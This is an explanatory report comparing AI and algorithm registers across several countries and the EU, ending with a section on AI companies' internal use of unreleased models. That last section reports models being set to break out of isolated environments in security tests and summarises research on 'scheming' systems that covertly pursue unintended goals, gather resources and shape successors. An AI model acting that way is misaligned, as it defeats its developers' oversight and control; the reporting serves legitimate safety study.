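The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information, identified 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions and searched their websites for any sign that they did so. It published the results in January 2026 in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, nine referred to automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on automating decisions.

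The 19 agencies were not necessarily hiding something, because they may never have used their legal power to automate decisions. The reviewers did not ask them, but found outside evidence that at least two were probably automating decisions.

A disclosure rule that covers only AI can leave other automation undisclosed. One regulator wrote in its AI transparency statement that it did not use AI in decision-making without human oversight, yet its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may have been accurate, since a fee calculator need not involve AI, but a reader could easily have assumed that a person worked out the fees.

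Simple automation can also do serious harm. In the Robodebt scandal, the Australian government calculated welfare debts by averaging people's incomes, and a royal commission found that this did not follow social security law's rules for calculating income. Averaging is ordinary arithmetic, so a scheme like this might never appear in an AI statement. The OAIC therefore recommended that agencies disclose all types of automated decision-making, including simple calculators.

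It has since put this into guidance. A version published in July 2026 has a new section on automated decisions and AI, according to the OAIC's *ICON alert edition 30*. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will also require agencies to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The Australian Taxation Office warned that a further framework in preparation would leave it with three separate publication requirements under three Acts. To address this, the OAIC lets agencies link to information they have already published elsewhere, which saves them work but may mean readers have to follow the links to get a full answer.

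### Germany's voluntary platforms

Germany's nearest equivalent to a federal register is the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), or MaKI. It opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in operation. Its stated role is to serve as the federal administration's central AI transparency register, and it is also meant to help public bodies share and reuse tools. The larger Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS), which the research ministry funds, showcases 1,305 AI projects, many of them in industry and research.

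Peljto and colleagues audited both platforms in 2026. They took their standard from Lorenz's 2025 proposal for a national register, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Lorenz wanted mandatory reporting, 30 fields per system, and an entry within two weeks of the system going into use. The responsible body would get a reminder every four months to update the entry, and would have to report substantial changes and make a final update within four weeks of retiring the system. The register would also store dated versions of every entry so readers could see what had changed.

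Peljto and colleagues turned these requirements into a checklist and marked each item as met, partly met, not met or impossible to check from outside. The results for three of the proposal's goals show how much the assessment depended on what outsiders could see.

| Goal and platform | Met | Partly met | Not met | Could not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed information on systems: MaKI | 25 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
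| Detailed information on systems: PLS | 23 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Review of submitted data: MaKI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Review of submitted data: PLS | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Traceability and reporting duties: MaKI | 2 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Traceability and reporting duties: PLS | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

MaKI's score for detailed information overstates how much detail it provides. The checklist gives an institution's logo the same weight as the results of a fundamental rights assessment, and it often gives credit for having a field even if nobody fills it in. MaKI has fields for data protection assessments, but they were blank, without explanation, for every system the auditors analysed. PLS has no such fields, although it is a showcase for innovation, so it is a little unfair to judge it by the standards of a government register.

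The auditors could not check any of Lorenz's deadlines for creating and updating entries, or tell whether either platform keeps old versions. Such rules and archives may exist internally, but neither platform publishes its update duties, so readers cannot know whether anyone is responsible for keeping an entry current.

In May 2026 MaKI listed 115 active systems and 205 others, ranging from planned to decommissioned, so 36% were in operation. Peljto and colleagues state in a footnote that two-thirds of the entries are operational, but that is probably the share not in operation (205 of 320, or 64%).

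They found no MaKI entries from the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police, despite what they call credible reports of AI in law enforcement. The example they cite concerns police in one German state, which is weak evidence about the federal forces. But registration is voluntary, so either force could use AI extensively without registering it.

### What each arrangement makes easier to find

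A central list like Canada's is best for questions that involve many departments. Das and colleagues could use it to count 46 systems from Microsoft and to see that several departments had adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. Doing the same with 110 Australian web pages would be slow, and often impossible, because many agencies do not name their systems. The Canadian register is much less helpful to someone who wants to challenge a particular decision, because it contains so little information about what officials do with a system's output.

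The Australian statements work better for people who already know which agency they are dealing with. Some give the name and telephone number of the responsible official. Agencies can also state that they use no AI, as 14 did, whereas an institution absent from the Canadian register may have no AI or may have been missed by the compilers. But finding a particular system or comparing agencies requires reading the statements one by one.

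Officials can use MaKI to find tools to reuse and people to ask about them. Outsiders can also see some projects before they go into use, when there may still be time to object. Lorenz would exclude planned systems from a national register to keep it relevant to the public, while Pénicaud recommends including them so that citizens can take part early. Pénicaud has the better argument, provided each entry clearly shows whether the system is in use. MaKI does not indicate how many systems public bodies have chosen to leave out.

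## China's algorithm filings and the European Union's high-risk database

German agencies face no penalty for leaving a system out of MaKI, but China and the European Union make registration a condition of offering certain AI systems, and their rules cover private companies. A Chinese company that fails to register a public chatbot may be unable to launch it, and the EU is building a database in which companies must register certain systems before selling them.

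### Who has to file in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the Chinese system, called *beian*, which means placing something on record with the authorities. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) traces how it grew. Binding rules took effect for recommendation algorithms in March 2022, for synthetic images, video and voices in January 2023, and for generative AI in August 2023. A national safety standard for generative AI followed in 2025.

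A company must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". The regulations do not define either phrase. In practice, the duty applies to every AI service open to the public in China, including chatbots, image generators, programming interfaces to models, and services developed by foreign companies.

A model used only by its developer's staff would probably not need a filing, because the duty falls on companies that provide a service and depends on how that service might influence the public. Pi and colleagues do not discuss purely internal use, and the undefined phrases leave the regulator some room for interpretation. But if this reading is right, a developer could use a powerful model for its own programming and research for months before it had to file anything.

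### From filing to publication

A company goes through four stages:

1. It submits information about itself, its algorithm and its product through the regulator's website. It includes a security self-assessment, for which there are seven templates. The one for recommendation algorithms covers the diversity of content, for example, while the one for generative AI covers the security of the model and its data.
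2. Officials review the filing. For a large generative model, the company must also deal with the regulator's local office, which consults it repeatedly and tests the model. This part of the process has no explicit legal basis.
3. The regulator issues a filing number and adds the algorithm to its next public list.
4. The company reports any change to the filed information within ten working days. If it closes a recommendation service, it has 20 working days to cancel the filing.

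Services and large models have separate filing tracks, so a company that offers a chatbot based on its own model may have to complete both.

The regulator receives far more than it publishes.

| | What the company files | What the public list contains |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Business licence, identity documents, proof that the person responsible for the algorithm works there, letter of commitment | Company name |
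| Algorithm | Data sources, architecture, logic, risk measures, self-assessment | Name, category, main purpose, filing number |
| Product | How users reach the algorithm, monthly active users, personalisation controls, protection for young people | Name of the application |
| Large models only | Service agreement, rules for labelling data, list of blocked keywords, test questions | None of these |

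The regulator has released the public lists in batches since August 2022, as Word documents, with no search page. Anyone who wants to analyse the lists has to download and combine the files.

### What the filings reveal

In November 2025 the lists contained 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. Generative AI services offered directly to users made up 67.3% of the algorithms, and generative AI supplied to other businesses made up another 20.0%. Most organisations (76%) had filed only one algorithm. Tencent had filed the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19.

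Pi and colleagues argue that such totals help outsiders understand an industry even when each entry contains very little. The totals show how quickly companies moved into generative AI, but they are a poor guide to which companies matter most. The five organisations with the most filings account for only 105 of the 5,822, or less than 2%, and DeepSeek, which released a famous model in January 2025, had just two. Local subsidies may also inflate the count. Shenzhen, for instance, has offered up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm.

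DeepSeek's first filing appeared in June 2024, seven months before that release. It may have covered an earlier product, but readers cannot tell because the public fields do not include a model version. A filing number could serve as a persistent identifier if a company kept it through every update, but readers still could not see what had changed.

There is some evidence of enforcement. App stores have removed apps that did not comply and now require a filing number for new ones. A company that does not file can be fined, and in extreme cases the staff responsible can face criminal charges. But Pi and colleagues do not estimate how many services should have filed, so coverage is unknown. They also could not observe how officials verify the submissions or whether the regulator has enough capacity to do so. The rules set a strict ten-day deadline, but the lists do not show how many companies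 meet it.

### How the British and Chinese registers differ

Pi and colleagues compared China's register with Britain's, using 17 Chinese documents, nine British ones, and the published entries. They looked at each country's aims, legal basis, scope, required information, and rules for publishing and updating entries. They deliberately did not judge which register works better.

| | China | Britain |
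|---|---|---|
| Who files | Mostly private companies | Mostly central government |
| Template | Varies with the type of algorithm | The same for every tool |
| Government approval needed before launch | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting changes | Ten working days | None |
| Who sees the detailed information | The regulator | Everyone |

The study identifies functions of registers beyond transparency. A register can act as a checkpoint before release, as the Chinese one does, give officials and researchers an overview of a whole industry, and serve as infrastructure for later rules. China added generative AI to a system built for recommendation algorithms, and in 2025 it added requirements on labelling AI-generated content to the same procedure.

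This last function is probably the most useful for anyone designing a register of frontier AI, because nobody can write a complete schema for a technology that changes this fast. The checkpoint's usefulness is harder to judge because the study relies on public documents, which show that officials have the power to block a launch but not how well they choose which launches to block.

A British example shows what each country's register lacks. In 2022 two English police forces published a record for DARAT, a tool for grading the risk of future domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had not updated the record, and Pi and colleagues learned only from other sources that the project was on hold. China's deadline would in theory have prompted an update. But the public could not tell if a Chinese company ignored the deadline,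 because China's public list has no field for a system's status or its assessments.

### Who registers in the EU database

The EU's AI Act is narrower. It requires registration mainly for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 49* sets out the duty to register, and its *Article 71* sets out who can read the entries.

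| Who registers | What they register | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Itself and the system | Everyone |
| Provider that judges its system in a listed area not to be high-risk | Itself and the system | Everyone |
| Public authority using a high-risk system | Itself and its use of the system | Everyone |
| Any of these, for policing, migration, asylum or border control | A shorter set of fields | The Commission and certain national authorities |
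| Provider testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions | The test | The Commission and market surveillance authorities, unless the provider agrees to publication |

High-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

In the public section, a provider of a high-risk system gives its contact details, the system's name and purpose, and a short description of its data and logic. It also states whether the system is still on the market and in which countries. Springlex's unofficial copy of the 2024 fields includes the instructions for use and the declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system meets the Act's requirements. Statewatch's *Annex II* notes that providers have to keep their entries up to date. Entries must be machine-readable, so they should be easier for researchers to work with than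 China's Word documents.

Private companies that only use a high-risk system do not have to register, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If an employer buys software to rank job applicants, a rejected applicant may find the software in the database, but the entry will not show that this employer used it. One entry could cover a handful of users or thousands. The provider also controls most of what readers see, and Peljto and colleagues cite a 2023 warning from Busuioc, Curtin and Almada that this leaves disclosure open to manipulation.

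### Registering systems judged not to be high-risk

A provider can decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls within a listed area, perhaps because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must still register the system, so outsiders can question the decision.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act that would have removed this requirement, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Lawmakers restored it in a provisional deal in May 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

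The same law deleted two fields from these entries: the countries where the system was available, and a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk. Readers will still see which legal exception the provider relied on, but not how it applied to the system.

The second deletion is a mistake. The main reason to publish these entries is to let people check the provider's judgement, and they need a summary of the reasons to do that. Providing one would also have taken little extra work, because the provider must document its full assessment anyway. National authorities can request that assessment, but they first need some reason to suspect that it is wrong. Even the formulaic explanations in the American inventory let readers see how little reasoning some agencies had given.

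### When registration starts

Registration appears to start in practice on 2 December 2027, although the law is unclear. The 2026 amendments postponed the definition of high-risk systems, and most duties attached to them, from 2 August 2026 to that date, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. But the amendments did not postpone Article 49, which requires registration and is in a different section of the Act.

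Henning (2026) suggested in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that companies might still have to register by 2 August 2026, but also reported that the European Commission would not open the database until the second half of 2027. On a literal reading, companies must register in a database that is not yet open, using a definition that does not yet apply. The Commission gives December 2027 as the date for the obligations on Annex III systems, and authorities seem very unlikely to fine anyone before then.

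Many existing systems may never enter the database. A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new rules apply can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could use an old recruitment system for years without its provider registering it. The exemption also gives providers a reason to launch systems before the rules apply.

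There is no evidence yet on how well companies comply. The Commission has put what appears to be a trial version of the database online, but its existence is not evidence of coverage. Even after the launch, a missing entry alone won't show whether the system is exempt, its provider has broken the law, or the entry is in the non-public section.

### Research and internal use under the AI Act

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. It also exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A company can therefore train and test a model in its laboratory without registering it in the database.

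The exemption for work before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Under *Annex IX* (2024), each registered test gets an identification number that is unique across the EU. The public normally cannot see the record, so people may learn about a system only after the provider has finished testing it.

The registration duty can apply to internal use, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. A developer that used its own model there to rank job applicants would normally have to register the system. It could use the same model to write code without registering, because programming is not one of the listed areas, and running AI experiments would not require an entry either. These are among the most important internal uses of frontier models. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which a code of practice spells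 out, do not involve this database.

### What a confidential tier gains and loses

The usual argument for a confidential tier is that companies and agencies will tell a regulator things they would never publish. China's register works this way. Officials can read about a model's architecture and data, and receive its list of blocked keywords. Publishing that list would help users evade the filter. It would also show citizens what the government wants companies to censor, so keeping it secret protects the regulator from scrutiny as well as the company.

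By contrast, entries in the non-public section of the EU database contain less information than the public ones. A provider of a police system fills in seven of the 13 fields for high-risk systems and leaves out the description of data and logic, the certificates, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. A regulator looking only at the database would learn less about software for identifying suspects than the public could learn about software for grading exams.

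Regulators can use other powers to obtain the missing documents, and a short entry at least tells them that a system exists. There are also good reasons to limit what a hacked database could reveal about police methods. But the public cannot see these systems in the database, and the regulator learns little from their entries. Statewatch's *Automating authority* complains that the EU is building infrastructure for security AI "away from the public eye", and the database will not help with that.

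A confidential tier is worth having if it gives the regulator detailed information and someone independent can check that the regulator uses it. China's regulator appears to get detailed information but not to face an independent check. The EU's non-public section gives regulators too little detail, and neither Article 49 nor Article 71 provides for an independent check.

The Commission could easily improve the database by publishing the number of non-public entries each year, by country and area, without naming any system. Articles 49 and 71 do not require such a count. If a country whose police were known to use facial recognition had no entries, journalists and members of parliament would know to ask why.

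## Coverage, staleness and users compared across registers

Only the Dutch and British registers have a numerical estimate of coverage, and the British one dates from before registration was compulsory.

| Register | Legal force | Entries | Best evidence on coverage | Update rule | Version history | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Political agreement | 1,450 (June 2026) | 73% of the ministries' own lists; 2% of Open State's estimated total | No general deadline | Daily copies | Campaigners, researchers |
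| Britain | Government policy | 136 (August 2026) | At most 15% of an outside list (2023) | Review recommended every few months | Dated earlier versions | Campaigners, researchers |
| United States | Statute | 3,611 (2025 cycle) | Unknown | Replaced yearly | Yearly files that are hard to link | Auditors, Congress, reporters, researchers |
| Canada | Government commitment | 409 (November 2025) | Unknown | No updates planned for this version | One release so far | Researchers |
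| Germany (MaKI) | Voluntary | 320 (May 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Researchers |
| China | Regulation | 5,822 (November 2025) | Unknown | Report changes within ten working days | Changes not visible to the public | App stores, researchers |
| EU database | Regulation | Not yet open | None yet | Providers must keep entries current | Unknown | None yet |

Australian agencies publish general statements rather than entries, so they are not in the table.

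The number of entries is the easiest thing to compare across registers and probably the least informative. Das and Guha found that 91% of Dutch entries, about 1,400, describe systems in operation. Nearly 60% of the American entries are for pilots or systems not yet deployed, so at most about 1,500 are in operation. The Dutch government surely uses much less AI than the American one, but its register also covers ordinary rule-based software, and nearly 200 municipalities have published in it.

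### What the schemas ask for

Das and Guha collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries, from 14 national lists and two multi-country repositories. They reduced the different schemas to 23 comparable fields, merging, for example, "human review required" and "human intervention". All 16 lists name the system and the organisation responsible, and 14 include a description and the system's status. By their count, only the United States has a field for appeals. The Netherlands and the United States have fields for risks, France and the Netherlands for the legal basis, and France and the United States for external evaluation.

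This count understates the British register, whose template has sections on both risks and appeals. Das and Guha may have used the summary data attached to the British records rather than the full text, which would also explain why they found those records almost 100% complete. They left China out because they found only a lookup page, and the address they give for it is the industry ministry's. Pi and colleagues had compiled their 5,822 algorithms from the internet regulator's Word documents.

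The average share of fields completed ranged from 54.9% in the United States to 100% in Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore. But the average American entry has 11 or 12 of the 23 fields filled in, compared with five in Argentina and eight in Singapore. Some American questions apply only to deployed high-impact systems, and it is unclear how far Das and Guha accounted for this.

Governments do not seem to be settling on a common template. On average, two lists shared 53% of the fields that appeared in either. Pairs of lists launched within two years of each other were only slightly more alike than other pairs, and chance could explain the difference.

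### Estimating a total from two lists

Das and Guha also checked how many systems appear in both a national list and one of the two international repositories. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many animals live in an area, and the same method can estimate how many systems a government has.

Norway's national list had 179 records. Public Sector Tech Watch, an EU repository, had 65 Norwegian records, of which 48 were also on the national list. The national list therefore included 48 of 65, or 74%, of the systems in the repository. If the repository is a fair sample of all Norwegian systems, the national list should include about 74% of those too. The estimated total is

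$$\frac{179 \times 65}{48} \approx 242.$$

The two lists together contain 196 different systems, which would leave about 46 on neither. Chance alone could move the estimate by about 30 in either direction.

Das and Guha did not calculate totals, but their counts give these results for the four countries that have both a national list and records in the EU repository.

| Country | National list | EU repository | On both | Estimated total | Implied coverage of national list |
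|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 242 | 74% |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 565 | 21% |
| Britain | 133 | 135 | 6 | 2,993 | 4% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 28,131 | 5% |

The Norwegian figure is plausible, but the Dutch one isn't, because the calculation assumes that both lists are independent samples of the same systems and that the researchers found every match.

The two Dutch lists cover different kinds of system. The Algorithm Register accepts anything that fits its broad definition of an algorithm, while Das and Guha took from the EU repository only records with AI as the main technology. Most of the register's entries may therefore have been unable to match. If only a tenth of them were AI, and all nine matches were among those, the estimate would fall from 28,000 to about 2,800.

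The lists are probably not independent either. Pilots make up 41% of the EU repository across all countries, but nearly all entries in the Dutch register are for systems in operation. If the repository tends to include new projects and the register established ones, they will overlap less than two random samples would, and the estimate will be too high. Norway could have the opposite problem. If the people who compiled one list had consulted the other, some of the 48 matches would be copies, and the true total would be higher than 242.

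Das and Guha must also have missed some matches. They compared names, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions, using machine translation for documents not in English. They found 490 possible pairs across all countries and accepted 81 after checking them by hand, but had no complete list to show how many real matches they had missed. Nine more Dutch matches would halve the estimate to about 14,000. Even if every assumption held, nine matches are so few that the true number of systems could be anywhere from about 15,000 to 60,000.

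The Dutch register has three very different coverage figures, each measured against a different total: 73% of what ministries had listed themselves, 5% of the Dutch records in the EU repository, and 2% of Open State's estimated total. They can all be correct, but a coverage figure means little without the definition of a system and the source of the total.

Two lists can give a useful estimate if different people compile them using a shared definition and identifier. Choosing organisations at random and inspecting everything they run would be more reliable. The local Dutch audits came close to this, but they covered only five municipalities, which were not chosen at random. The audit of the register's completeness that van Marum requested could apply this method nationally.

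### Staleness under three update rules

If a government agency adds a data source to a system in January 2026, how soon readers learn of it depends on the register's update rule.

Under yearly replacement, readers have to wait for the next release to see a change. If the next American cycle follows the last one's timetable, the January change will first appear in the combined file in April 2027, 15 months later. An agency can update the list on its own website sooner, as Homeland Security did when it retired the Hurricane Score. Yearly replacement makes every agency look at its entries again, but each new American file also replaces the old answers, and readers often cannot link the new answers to the old ones.

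With continuous editing, as in the Netherlands and Britain, the change could appear the next day or never. For example, Amsterdam used Public Eye to count pedestrians and manage crowds. The city has marked the system "out of use" but kept its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last changed on 10 September 2025. By contrast, nobody updated the British record for DARAT, the domestic abuse tool, when the project was on hold.

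Rapid growth can hide staleness in a register. The Dutch register had 675 entries at the start of 2025 and 1,450 in June 2026. If officials removed few of the original entries, nearly half of the register was at least 17 months old by June 2026. But almost 30% of entries had appeared since July 2025, according to the Algorithm Register dashboard, so the average entry looked reasonably recent even if officials never revisited the old ones.

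Readers of a register that isn't updated, such as Canada's first release, never learn when a listed system changes. But Canada's whole list has the same date, so nobody should mistake it for a current one. Readers of the Dutch and British registers have to judge separately whether each entry is current.

A yearly check is probably the most valuable of these rules for a reader who wants to know whether an entry is still true. It is compatible with continuous editing, since an official could correct an entry at any time and also confirm once a year that it is accurate. The register would need to keep old versions and record separate dates for the last change and the last check.

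### How much anyone uses the registers

The Dutch dashboard has monthly totals for organisations and entries but none for visitors. Amsterdam and Helsinki do not appear to publish visitor figures for their registers either. Researchers who studied the American, British, Canadian, German and Chinese registers analysed rules and entries, not readership. The British evaluation of March 2026 also analysed published records. So it is unknown how many people read these registers or whether the number is rising.

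The closest thing to user research is ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study for the Dutch interior ministry. ICTU interviewed 50 people in 43 sessions and watched them click through the national register. Eight sessions were with oversight authorities, eight with specialists and academics, four with citizens and two with journalists. Most interviewees found the register clear and reliable, but many could not find the page that lists the algorithms without the interviewer's help. A search for "parkeren" ("to park") gave no results, although a search for "parkeer" worked. ICTU also noted that people with a problem often know which organisation they are dealing with but not the name of its algorithm.

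Empty and badly completed fields irritated the interviewees. They suggested options such as "not relevant", "not done" and "we are working on this", so that readers would know why a field had no content. Two years later, the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Rotterdam* page still had "Field not filled in" under impact assessment for a system that measures groundwater levels. The system may not have needed an assessment, but readers could not tell that from the entry.

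Justid (2023), a Dutch judicial information service, showed a citizen panel its two published entries and asked what else the participants wanted to know. Studies like these can improve a register, but they do not show how many people would have looked for the entries on their own, because the researchers invited the participants and showed them the entries.

Other evidence of use comes from what people have done with the entries:

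- **Journalism.** The best examples are American. Reporters used the inventory to find unfinished FBI assessments and to see which agencies relied on Claude. British reporters have mostly covered how many records there are, although some have described individual tools.
- **Research and campaigning.** For Bagchi (2025), in *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, the Bits of Freedom study of data protection in the ten largest Dutch municipalities, the national register was one source among several. Much of the academic research is about the registers themselves.
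- **Parliamentary work.** Dutch members of parliament have passed motions about filling the register. One asks ministries to add new high-risk algorithms, test them against human rights and report progress every year, according to Ministerie van EZ. The British committee also asked about missing records. The American senators went further, because the audit they requested used the inventory to examine the government's use of generative AI.
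- **Litigation.** There is no clear example of a court case that began with a register entry. The Dutch case over welfare fraud detection came before the national register, and the British charity learned about the sham marriage tool through its own investigations.

Chinese app stores are unusual users because they only need to know whether a filing exists. Even a public entry with very little detail is enough for them.

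Van Marum told the Dutch parliament that the register increasingly serves public bodies, supervisors and academics as well as citizens, but the letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties gives no figures to support this. The claim may well be true, but the ministry could easily find out more by publishing page views and asking visitors why they came.

### What happened when experts tried to use an entry

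The study of Avola, the welfare benefits tool, is the most detailed test of what a reader can do with one entry. *The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper describing the study's plan, proposed treating a register as a gateway. An entry can then give a simple overview and direct readers to more detailed documents elsewhere in the organisation.

In the full study, de Troya and colleagues drew a map of the people, rules and technology around Avola, based mainly on the register entry. Six of the eight participants then attended one of two three-hour mapping workshops. Two worked for the municipality, two for ombudsmen and two for civil society groups. Each spent 40 minutes correcting a printed copy of the map, then compared maps with the others in the group.

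The civil society participants wanted to know who had carried out the impact assessments, when, and whether the results still applied to the current version of the software. The entry recorded only that the municipality had completed the assessments. The municipal staff added the political bodies that approve and oversee the system. The ombudsmen's staff added the least, because they were more interested in how a decision affected someone than in how the system worked. One of them thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

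De Troya and colleagues merged the six maps and used a method from industrial safety engineering to look for ways the system could fail. The method has four steps:

1. Decide what losses to prevent, such as wrongly denying someone benefits.
2. Map who controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive.
3. Look for actions that could be unsafe, including a failure to act.
4. Work out how these could combine to cause a loss.

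In one hypothetical scenario, Avola receives outdated personal data and wrongly recommends refusing benefits. The caseworker is supposed to catch the mistake but trusts the software because it applies the law. The citizen's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, who treats it as a one-off. Nobody adds up the complaints, so nobody notices that the error keeps happening. The register entry correctly states that a caseworker makes the final decision and that a complaints procedure exists, but this doesn't show that either safeguard works. The researchers did not find that Avola had wrongly refused anyone benefits.

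The municipality let de Troya and colleagues read its human rights assessment of Avola. Officials had answered a question about error rates by writing that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. This is a serious problem for the gateway idea. A link to the assessment would have helped readers learn who took part and what they considered, but not how often the tool was wrong, because the municipality had not measured it.

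The register left staff from ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups with more questions than answers. That still had some value, since a watchdog needs to know what to ask. But these experts had three hours, a prepared map and access to researchers who had already spoken to the municipality. A citizen reading the entry alone would find it much harder to come up with the same questions.

### What explains the better registers

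A legal duty to register helps less than one might expect. Many American agencies ignored theirs in 2023, but the number with entries nearly doubled the next year under the same statute, after OMB issued common fields and definitions. The Dutch register more than doubled in 17 months without a law, but the British register, which was mainly voluntary, had only seven records after more than two years. Some pressure seems necessary, but it can come from a minister's promise to parliament. China's rules probably have the most force, but nobody has measured coverage there.

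The best evidence that coverage depends on **staff** comes from two bodies under the Dutch finance ministry. By mid-2025 the customs service had published all of its impactful algorithms, while the benefits agency was well behind, even though the childcare affair had brought it more public attention. Neither had a legal duty to publish. The ministry attributed the delay partly to a shortage of staff. That explanation is convenient for the ministry, but it fits what happened at the Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which found many more algorithms once it had a task force.

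Central staff need to do more than promote the register. The Dutch interior ministry (BZK) organises regional tours to draw attention to its register, but 43% of municipalities had no entries in June 2026. Britain's central team checks each record before publication, which is more useful for quality but doesn't address tools that departments never submit. Canada's central staff produced 409 entries at once but didn't create a routine for keeping them current.

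**Outside lists** are good at exposing omissions. Australian researchers found 23 bodies with transparency statements that were missing from the government's list. It is less clear that outside lists improve registers. British officials promised to name contested tools after the Public Law Project spent years investigating them, but the charity was also lobbying for a stronger mandate. Despite the promise, the Home Office does not seem to have published a record for the sham marriage tool, one of the best-known systems on the charity's list.

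Publicity alone seems to do little to get systems registered. The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers attracted international press attention in 2020, and The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* reported that both cities planned to add more systems that autumn. By 2024, Amsterdam's own register had grown from three systems to four, although the city had also put 41 records in the national register. Publicity may matter more when officials have to answer questions on a fixed date. For example, ten British records appeared two days before a parliamentary committee took evidence.

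The national cases cannot separate these explanations. In Britain, the mandate, the definition of its scope, the committee's inquiry and the charity's campaign all came within about a year. The American improvement followed both OMB's new instructions and a critical GAO audit. Countries with more pressure for transparency may also be more likely to pass laws, hire staff and have active watchdogs, so comparing countries does not help much.

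The Dutch ministries offer a better test because they set different deadlines under the same national rules. The economic affairs ministry aimed to publish its known impactful algorithms by March 2026. The infrastructure ministry told each of its units to publish at least one in 2025 and the rest in 2026 at the latest, according to Ministerie van IenW. The defence ministry declined to speed up publication. A researcher could use the register's daily copies to check whether entries increased just before each deadline and whether officials maintained them afterwards. The ministries chose their own dates, so those most willing to publish may have set the earliest deadlines, but this would still be stronger evidence than a comparison of national totals.

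## What AI companies have disclosed about internal deployments

No public register lists the frontier models that AI companies use internally. Outsiders learn about this use from journalists, from what the companies choose to publish and, to a small extent so far, from legally required reports. Companies disclosed a good deal about internal use in 2026, but often only after something had gone wrong.

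### How companies use a model before releasing it

Programming is probably the largest internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Some of that code comes from models already released, so the share written by unreleased models is unknown.

Unreleased models also do research. OpenAI assigned about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that work on their own) to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Another internal model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the same model also found a better way to train a small language model in an internal test. The training result is much less impressive mathematically, but it is a small-scale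 version of the work OpenAI's own researchers do. OpenAI also uses its strongest models to test security, by having teams of them try to break out of its isolated computing environments so that staff can find the weak points.

During training, the developer is still changing the model. During testing, staff give it tasks to see what it does. In a deployment, people give it tasks because they want the results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, distinguished three stages. The table follows 日本時事新聞's detailed Japanese account of the post, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

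| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in an isolated environment | Isolation, monitoring |
| Staff use | Everyday work outside that environment | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
| Release | Use by customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers, later investigation |

Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

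In the research stage, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use a model for their work, for instance through a staff version of ChatGPT, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and computing infrastructure. A model that edits company code could introduce a mistake into the software that trains the next model, whereas a mistake during a test normally spoils only the test.

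OpenAI's stages do not quite match the usual meaning of internal deployment. The company gives the Navier–Stokes project as an example of research, so by its definition those 10,000 agents were not deployed, although they were doing real work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", which would include those agents. Two companies with identical practices could therefore report different numbers of internal deployments if they used different definitions.

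### Why the most capable systems may be the least visible

Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, published their report in April 2025. Their argument has four steps:

1. The most advanced AI systems exist inside their developers before they exist anywhere else.
2. Developers have a strong reason to use them for AI research, because skilled AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable staff they have.
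3. A company that speeds up its research in this way pulls further ahead of its competitors, which gives it a reason to release less.
4. It may then use some of its best systems only internally, possibly for as long as they are in service. Outside researchers would know least about the systems that can do most.

They worry most about two dangers, both of which could arise without anyone outside the company using the model. The first is that a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could gather resources and shape its successors while helping with research. The second is that a company could accumulate great power before governments noticed, weakening democratic institutions.

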